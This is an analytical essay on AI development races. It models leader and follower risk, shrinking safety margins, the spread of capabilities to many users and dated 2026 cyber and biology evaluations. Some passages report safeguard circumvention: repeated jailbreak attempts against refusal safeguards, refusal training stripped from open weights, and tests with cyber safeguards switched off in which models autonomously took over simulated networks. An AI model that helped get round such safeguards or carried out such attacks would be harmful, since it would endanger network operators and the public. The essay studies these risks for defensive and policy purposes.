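Safety research continues during the pauses, so after the 24-month pause the leader finishes with two extra years of safety knowledge, while the follower is still at a less dangerous level. If the danger ends when the leader finishes, the risk is 7 percent. If it doesn't, the follower still has the most dangerous part of the capability range ahead of it, because Gan puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half. The follower also builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Converting the two percentages into cumulative hazard gives about 0.07 and 1.56, so about 95 percent of the hazard comes from the follower after the leader has finished.

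The assumption also changes which policy looks best. If the first arrival ends the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader carries a 29 percent risk, compared with 67 percent for a slow crawl. If the danger continues, the risk with the pause rises to 94 percent, while the risk with the crawl stays at 67 percent because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, leaving almost no development for afterwards.

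Even with the same technology, speeds and safety programs, the closure rule determines whether the leader or the follower is the greater danger. In the full-speed race with first-arrival closure, the leader's system accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk and the follower's for 13. If both countries must finish, the leader's cumulative hazard is still about 1.39, but a total risk of 99 percent implies that the follower's is at least twice that.

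A follower as careful as the leader would still add a great deal of risk. If two independent developments each carry a 75 percent risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.25² = 94 percent, which matches Gan's result for a full-speed race in which the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. The follower's caution reduces risk more after the leader pauses. With a 12-month pause and danger that lasts until each developer finishes, the risk falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower matches the leader's rate of safety learning. If the follower keeps its own slower program but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 percent.

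Sharing safety knowledge is thus one way a first safe system could reduce the danger from later ones. The winner could also use its system defensively, to stop others from finishing or to protect against whatever they build. It would need control of its system and enough time. In the full-speed race, the follower always needs at least 9.9 months to catch a leader that stops, so the winner would have at least that long. It would also have to be willing to act. Persuading a rival government to accept safety methods is very different from sabotaging its data centers, which that government might treat as an act of war. In the baseline, the danger can also end if the follower finishes first, although a less careful winner seems less likely to control its system.

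The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that control over the first systems would not be enough. Unless the first holder acted decisively, AGI would spread, and each new holder would have a reason to strike before the others did. The attacker would probably win by hiding while its system improved itself. The essay's author later added that the first holders would probably foresee this and act before AGI spread, even if doing so was risky. That would make first-arrival closure more plausible, but Gan's 7 percent doesn't include the risk of the act itself.

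An optimist could reply that a follower that catches up in technology may still be far behind in resources. By then, a winner whose AI ran factories and security forces could have built so much that a newly finished hostile system would have little chance. This argument requires that an AI advantage turn into physical strength quickly enough, and that the hostile system have to win an open contest. If it could do catastrophic harm with an engineered disease, for example, the defender's larger industry might not help in time. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, which compares defensive AI with hostile or uncontrolled AI, favors several layers of imperfect defenses but concludes that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain even if developers learn to make their own systems safe.

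A defense could also be only partly effective. If it removed half of the follower's remaining hazard after the 24-month pause, the total risk would be about 56 percent. It would have to remove about nine tenths of that hazard to bring the total risk down to 20 percent.

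## How catch-up shrinks the leader's safety margin

A follower can add danger before it has a dangerous system of its own by shrinking the leader's safety margin, which is how long the leader can delay for safety work before a follower catches up. A faster follower shortens this margin, and the leader's incentives determine how much of it the leader uses.

### Giving up safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers never finish a system, so their safety levels don't affect the outcome.

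A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. To win instead, it must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. It therefore accepts defeat if

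(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so

winner's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With more than two teams, Δ is the distance between first and second place.

Suppose enmity is 0.8. A leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses safety of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.15, at which point winning is worth no more to it than losing (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 percent. The leader's safety falls by 0.625, more than the 0.5 drop in its lead, because the closer follower is also willing to cut its own safety further, from 0.15 to 0.025.

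Lower enmity has the same effect as a wider lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the formula to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If each firm pledges half and values money it gives away 80 percent as much as money it keeps, enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.44. A leader 0.1 ahead then chooses safety of 0.225 instead of 0.125. However, the firms have to believe the promise, and a winner with a powerful enough AI might be able to ignore the courts.

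### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides who wins. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
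| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When teams know everyone's capability, adding teams always increases the danger, because it narrows the gap between the best two. That gap averages μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones cut safety. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely with five teams, so adding teams can reduce the risk when μ is high.

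Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a strong team that learns of an equally strong rival cuts safety it would otherwise have kept. Teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity, and knowing everyone's can be safer when both enmity and μ are low. AI developers are probably somewhere between these two cases, since they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

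### Races between countries

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a country's capability minus its safety exceeds its rival's by k, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With k at 0.2, the chance is 55 percent if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the winner's safety approaches Δ/e.

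More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a country's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would take, and the United States spent far more on building one than on safety.

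Decisiveness also changes how information about capabilities affects safety. Two countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower.

A leader can also misjudge its position. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A leader that wrongly thinks it is behind won't use the safety margin it has. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, though, so the cases don't test it.

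If a distant follower gives up, the leader may have little to fear until the follower gets close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Catch-up then adds a second risky user and puts pressure on the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work, a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A desperate follower has more reason to gamble on an unsafe system if it can't catch up any other way.

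Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's system affect safety, as in the models where every developer adds danger. A country that invests in safety then still loses speed but gets less of the benefit. With enmity of 0.9 and both countries' safety counting equally, countries that don't know their capabilities choose up to 45 percent less safety than they do when only the winner's safety counts.

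### How people behaved in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

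Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could have a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. At the 90 percent maximum, a winner who always chose Unsafe had a 10 percent chance of keeping the money.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
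| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found essentially no difference (an effect size of −0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how people behaved in the others. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

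People in the experiment behaved alike at 60 and 90 percent risk, which also conflicts with an earlier model of this kind of race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models players who copy successful strategies and always play either safe or unsafe. With the same speed advantage of 1.5 and a dominant final prize, unsafe play spreads when the risk is below about 78 percent, although safe play is better for the group from 33 percent upwards. The 60 and 90 percent groups fall on either side of the 78 percent threshold, so the model would predict different behaviour in each.

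The clearest pattern was that players matched their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were 2.4 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into about 70 percent. But this may be because some pairs were more reckless than others. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the effect fell from 1.9 times the odds to 1.3 times.

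The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step ahead instead raised the estimated odds by about 19 percent. The effect of position is hard to interpret because players can only get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the player in front is often the one who was more willing to take risks from the start.

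Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses of rivals and position in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. No group in the experiment developed the technology without a rival, so the results can't show how much competition itself added to risk-taking. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but we can learn little from it about how a company with safety staff and a board would act when its lead shrinks.

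### When the leader slows instead of stopping

Even a leader that wants to use its whole lead for safety has a limited amount of time. As explained above, a follower advances at a + dG a month, where a is its own research, G is the gap and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes. If the leader advances at v, the gap changes each month by

v − a − dG

The gap stops changing when this is zero, so it settles at

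G = (v − a)/d

If v is larger than a, the follower never fully catches up. It has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it slows until it advances only as fast as the leader. If v is smaller than a, the formula gives a negative gap, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader, though a leader close to finishing may still finish first.

In the earlier example, the gap was 12 points, the follower's own research added 0.4 points a month, and diffusion closed about 13 percent of the gap.

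| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap settles at | Catch-up time if the leader then stops | Follower overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (full speed) | 12 points | 12.1 months | never |
| 1.0 | 4.5 points | 6.9 months | never |
| 0.5 | 0.75 points | 1.7 months | never |
| 0.2 | – | – | after 16.5 months |
| 0 | – | – | after 12.1 months |

At half speed, the leader takes twice as long to cover any stretch of capability and still stays ahead. That could give it far more time for safety work than a single 12-month pause. But the catch-up time falls from 12.1 to 6.9 months, so the leader would have less time to stop if it discovered a serious problem. This decline is gradual, because the gap takes about five months to move halfway to its new level.

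The threshold rises as the follower's own research speeds up. In Gan's full model, the leader can match the pace of the follower's own research by spending about 0.86 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with the 50 percent it spends at full speed. The required share is so small because cutting computing power to a quarter only halves the pace of research.

Even so, this minimum rules out the slowest domestic plans. The best common rule for three developers in one country had them spend 0.06 percent on research, and a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Gan finds that a leader that must stay ahead, and that counts the follower's hazard as well as its own, does best with a constant research share of 2.5 percent, about forty times as much. The chance of catastrophe is then 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule with no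 foreign rival. Of the 57 points, 33 come from the follower's system, so the leader cannot remove most of the remaining risk by being careful at home.

### Why the margin shrinks during a pause

An agreement that stopped both countries could avoid this problem, and the gap would stay the same for as long as both complied. But the leader's protection against a follower that secretly resumed would still weaken, because both countries would keep installing chips.

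In Gan's scenario, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement after a year starts from the same capability as before, but its research runs twice as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because the leader's frozen system offers no more to copy than before. In the simple example, this raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.8 after one year and to 1.6 after two. The catch-up formula then gives the first row below. The other rows come from Gan's full model, in which research also keeps accelerating while the follower catches up.

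| Follower | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple example | 12.1 months | 8.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Gan's main scenario | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Same computing power as the leader, nothing copied | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The follower with equal computing power also starts six months behind. Its catch-up time falls fastest because it relies entirely on its own research, the part of catch-up that growing computing power speeds up. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the catch-up time in the main scenario still falls from 12 to 5.8 months over two years.

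Inspectors therefore have to work faster as a pause goes on. If they need ten months to discover a violation, they can warn the leader in time about one that begins on the first day of the pause. If the violation begins a year later, they would discover it more than a month after the follower had caught up. The leader also needs time to restart its own program, so the warning has to come before the follower catches up.

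Being overtaken may not be decisive, however. In one of Gan's cases, the follower secretly resumes at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader, but then has nothing left to copy and slows down. When the pause ends, the leader restarts and still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. Losing the lead matters more if the follower can use a temporary advantage, for example in a cyberattack, or if the leader reacts by abandoning its safety work.

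### What the leader does with the time

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model turns its whole lead into safety only because the model gives it no other way to use the lead. A real company could use the same months to develop stronger systems or serve more customers. A secure leader may slow down, as that model's formula predicts, but it may also race, as the leader does in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models when the follower is too far behind to be worth waiting for.

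In Gan's scenario, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the leader moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. If the leader stops safety research too and gives all its computing power to customers, the chance falls only to 71 percent. The follower gains 12 months on the leader in both cases. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and that safety research is as productive as Gan supposes. A government that protected the leader's margin by slowing the follower would get little of the benefit unless the leader also spent the extra time on safety.

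## How spread to many users raises the risk of misuse

The races described so far involve a handful of developers, but once a developer sells or publishes a capability, any of the thousands or millions of people who get it can misuse it.

Suppose n people or organisations hold a dangerous capability, and each has the same probability p of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so

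chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.01 percent, or one in ten thousand, the formula gives these results:

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Expected number of catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

With few holders, the risk is almost exactly n × p, so doubling the number of holders doubles the risk. As holders multiply, the percentage levels off because it measures only the chance of at least one catastrophe, while the expected number of catastrophes keeps growing. Only the first attack matters for human extinction, but the expected number in the last column is the better guide for attacks that each kill a large number of people.

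Nobody has measured p, the chance that a person with a given AI capability will use it to cause a catastrophe in a given year, for any capability. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that p is low. If 10,000 people have a capability and p is 0.01 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that a year passes without a catastrophe. If p were three times as high, that chance would still be 5 percent.

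### Holders who are neither independent nor alike

Holders are not independent if the same unknown fact affects all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the capability turns out to be useless for a catastrophic attack, and otherwise p is 0.02 percent. The average is still 0.01 percent, and with five holders the risk is still 0.05 percent. With 10,000 holders, the risk drops from 63 to 43 percent, because half the time no catastrophic attack is possible. In the other half, the risk is 86 percent and the expected number of attacks is two. This correlation makes it less likely that any attack happens, but more likely that several do. If one attacker publishes a method that works, imitation raises p for everybody else.

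Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other ten each have a 10 percent chance. The average is again about 0.01 percent, and the total risk is about 66 percent. Keeping the capability from those ten would lower the total risk to 1 percent, while keeping it from all the others would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

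A developer that runs its model on its own servers can try to find those ten people. OpenAI restricts help with cyber tasks more tightly for accounts it considers higher-risk. It reported that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, unless the developer detected the earlier attempts and stopped them.

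The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over access, which AISI points out is necessary for monitoring users and banning accounts. AISI also notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some open models hardly refuse even with that training intact. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

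### Cheaper computing creates more holders

More actors would acquire a given AI capability even if nobody leaked or published a model, because training a system with that capability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. The same spending buys better performance over time, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach a given performance.

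Each improvement has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. The performance effect lets a given budget buy a better model, which benefits the biggest spenders too. If everyone gets the same improvements, large investors keep finding new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the chips used for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, or cut it 160-fold over four years. The actual drop was similar. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

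Suppose language models follow the same rates, and a leader spends $100 million to train a system with a dangerous capability. A company with $1 million could train an equivalent system after about 3.6 years, and a group with $10,000 after about 7.2 years. But by the time the company succeeds, the leader could buy the equivalent of 100 times as much computing for $100 million as it could at the start. In practice, the leader's advantage would probably grow further, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their best algorithms secret.

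Publishing the weights removes the wait, because the group with $10,000 then has no training to pay for.

Whether the leader's advantage protects anyone depends on the danger. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Toner, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI needs to watch only the largest and most expensive systems. But a terrorist who wants to shut down a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job, even if a better one exists. The access effect therefore keeps adding people who could carry out the attack, however far ahead the leader gets.

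The leader's better model could still help the people defending the grid. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers use their newest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner thinks this partly works in some cases, but that society also needs many defenses that don't involve AI.

### Using the interval before a capability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, her suggestions include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner.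 She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

An invented example shows how the length of the buffer and the speed of preparation together affect the risk. Suppose 10,000 people get a capability at the same time. If they got it on the day the leader developed it, each would have a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year. Preparation starts that day, continues after the capability spreads, and halves this chance either every year or every six months.

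| Delay before the capability spreads | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens, if preparation halves the danger every year | The same, if it halves the danger every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 74% |
| 6 months | 76% | 49% |
| 12 months | 63% | 28% |
| 24 months | 39% | 8% |

With no delay and a yearly danger that halves each year, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent. A six-month delay, similar to the recent lag of open-weight models, helps only a little if preparation is slow. If nobody prepared at all, the yearly danger would never fall, and a delay would only postpone an inevitable catastrophe.

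Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's spread, for instance by holding back open releases, and researchers can forecast the capability sooner, so that preparation begins before anyone has built it. She opposes trying to block the spread forever, because the controls would have to become increasingly invasive as the capability got cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anybody with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear controls have been partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

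*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In the formula, adaptation lowers either p or the damage from each attack and leaves n unchanged. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is as likely as before to suffer a break-in, but it loses less. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on development and diffusion, which get harder to apply as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

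Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. Money for this has started to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

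Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, limits how fast AI transforms society. This is reassuring about some dangers, but it is a problem for their own remedy, resilience, which is mostly organisational change. A hospital trust has to find a budget, test an update and retrain its staff, while a criminal gang only has to install a program. If organisations adapt slowly, the buffer can run out before they have become much more resilient.

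Toner acknowledges that her approach may fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

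### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks are the best test of these ideas so far, because AISI measured what leading models could do during 2026 and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described what attackers were doing.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a marked improvement at multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI later used to test open-weight models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in. The Decoder reported that a newer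 version of Mythos later became the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some people doubted that Anthropic's Mythos model was a turning point. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the model with an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, and that skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

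By December the leading models had gone well beyond this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's two Astra models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

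AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore measures what the model can do for someone who has got past its safeguards, against a target with no active defenders. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's standard for a "Critical" cyber capability is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

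Real attacks have lagged behind capability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

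Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The two November statements are hard to reconcile completely. Victims' reports may have taken weeks to arrive, or the first statement may have been about newly discovered flaws and the second about all attacks that use AI.

The attackers were using programs that run AI agents to search a network for weaknesses. Security professionals had written these programs to test their clients' defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission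 in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The simple formula leaves out this kind of imitation, in which one good tool makes many attackers more capable at once.

The weaknesses were old. The agency found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, though later versions may not be. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what attackers want. So far, the spread of these tools seems to have raised the number of attempts more than the skill behind each one.

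Leading models became much better at attacking networks between April and December, and the NCSC saw more AI-assisted attacks from September onwards. Both are well documented. The agency's link between those attacks and cheap models is a judgment by people with access to the incidents, but it did not publish how many attacks used open models, how many used resold access, or how many would have happened anyway. The split between open models and resold access matters for comparing the risks from leaders and followers, because an attack with an open model usually depends on a follower's release, while an attack with resold access may use the leader's own product.

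The timing of the attacks is also weak evidence that they involved models as good as Mythos Preview, because attacks on familiar weaknesses don't require one. The attacks did increase between August and November, four to seven months after Mythos Preview was announced in April, which matches AISI's lag. If that lag stays the same, anybody could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, which is a reasonable date to plan for.

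Defenders did use the buffer. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which the open model GLM 5.3 took security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A leader that finds flaws faster than users install updates could therefore be supplying followers with targets.

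David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He cites a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can run an AI agent on somebody else's network and accept that it may break something, but a company that gave an agent the same freedom on its own network might shut down its business. The NCSC titled its response to the December test *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which suggests that the agency does not expect the reassuring parts of its November account to last.

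### Biology

Biology differs from hacking in one way that lowers the risk of misuse and another that raises it. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work that no chatbot can do for its user, so p may stay low even if many people have the model. But a pathogen that spreads from person to person can turn one success into a catastrophe, and people can't be protected overnight the way software can be patched. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) add, in a later version of their paper, that a better model may not be much of a defense here, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

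The best evidence on the laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

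The trial makes it unlikely that those models turned novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

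The result also conflicts with what some people expected from written tests. Toner quotes OpenAI's assessment that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concludes that the adaptation buffer for this danger had already begun. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a model can answer difficult biology questions without making its user much better at lab work. But Toner's advice to start preparing doesn't depend on the danger having arrived, because the buffer is meant for preparing beforehand.

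The age of the models limits what the trial can show about present risk. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, when the models they tested were more than half a year old. Open-weight developers have recently taken about that long to match a leading model. By the time the trial showed that the tested models were fairly safe in novices' hands, models of similar capability may already have been available to download, and the leading developers had moved on to more capable ones. The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists. There are far fewer of them, but they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so each could gain more from a model's advice.

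### A danger that leaders found first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a case that comes close to an ideal adaptation buffer. While testing unreleased models, they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government before the public and would not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

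Defenders had therefore begun to act before attackers knew what to look for. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

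Here the leaders' advantage worked as Pilz and colleagues hoped. Few people know the method and they have good reason to keep it secret, so both n and p in the formula are small. A replacement for the weak algorithms already exists, and defenders are working to make the capability worthless before n grows.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer with a similar model could probably find them too, and it now knows that they exist. If followers are four to seven months behind, they may have such a model around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own cryptography. Banks, hospitals and the makers of older devices will probably take longer to replace theirs.

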